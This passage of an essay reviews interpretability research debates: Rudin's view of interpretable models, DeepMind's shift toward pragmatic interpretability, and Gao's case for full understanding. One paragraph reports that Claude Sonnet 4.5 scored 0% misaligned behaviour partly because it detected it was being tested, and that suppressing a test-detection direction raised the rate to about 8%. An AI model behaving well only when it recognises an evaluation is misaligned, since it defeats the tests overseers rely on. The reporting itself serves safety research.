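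The reply is that Rudin makes her claim about accuracy mainly for structured data, whose inputs are already meaningful, such as a person's age. A language model receives tokens and has to construct its own features, and superposition arises in how it represents them. Rudin treats computer vision as a harder case too, although she thinks some interpretability is possible there without losing accuracy. Her standard of interpretability also assumes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Even if every neuron had one meaning, a layer with 8,192 of them would far exceed that limit.

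Her argument therefore gave little reason to expect a competitive language model with readable neurons. Her warning about research habits applies better to language models. She thought many researchers had never tried to build interpretable models because they believed a trade-off was unavoidable, and believing that such models are impossible would have the same effect.

### Where researchers now want effort to go

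The fullest retrospective is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind rather than the people who rejected interpretable-by-design architectures in 2023. DeepMind's team says it made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 work on SAEs and learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It had measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity without knowing how much a given improvement mattered. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

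The DeepMind team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with detecting tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to the post, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

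This example counts against both sides of the 2023 debate because it required neither a dictionary of features nor a new architecture. DeepMind's team is no more optimistic about interpretable designs than about SAEs. It acknowledges some progress on these designs but sees no sign that they will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

Gao defends the original ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which he describes as his personal opinion, not OpenAI's. He compares full understanding to finding a fault with a debugger rather than adding print statements and guessing. He expects future AI systems to differ from current ones, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

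Gao disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a unit's activations with ones predicted from its description and see whether the model still performs well, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions and tighten them over time. He admits that this creates poor incentives, because a more rigorous paper's results may look no more impressive than those of older papers.

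As evidence of progress, Gao cites a 2022 circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He notes that the comparison is loose because the older circuit came from an existing model and the newer ones from models built to be interpretable. His case for such models extends the 2022 argument about research tools. Researchers could use an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1 to learn how to build one at the level of GPT-2, even if nobody ever trains a frontier model that way.

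One commenter doubts that full understanding is possible, because an AI system absorbs much of the world's detail and no person could hold all of it in mind. Even a complete answer to one question would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. By contrast, *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that comparing methods with simple baselines favors whatever improves a score, which may not be what produces understanding.

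The two sides disagree less in practice than these arguments suggest. DeepMind's team wants ambitious work to continue as "one bet among several", and the commenter who doubts full understanding also wants the field to keep pursuing it. DeepMind usually gives an idea about two weeks to show results, but it makes an exception for new architectures because feedback on them takes longer. A field that applies the same deadline to architectures as to other work will tend to abandon architectures first, whether or not they are the worse idea.
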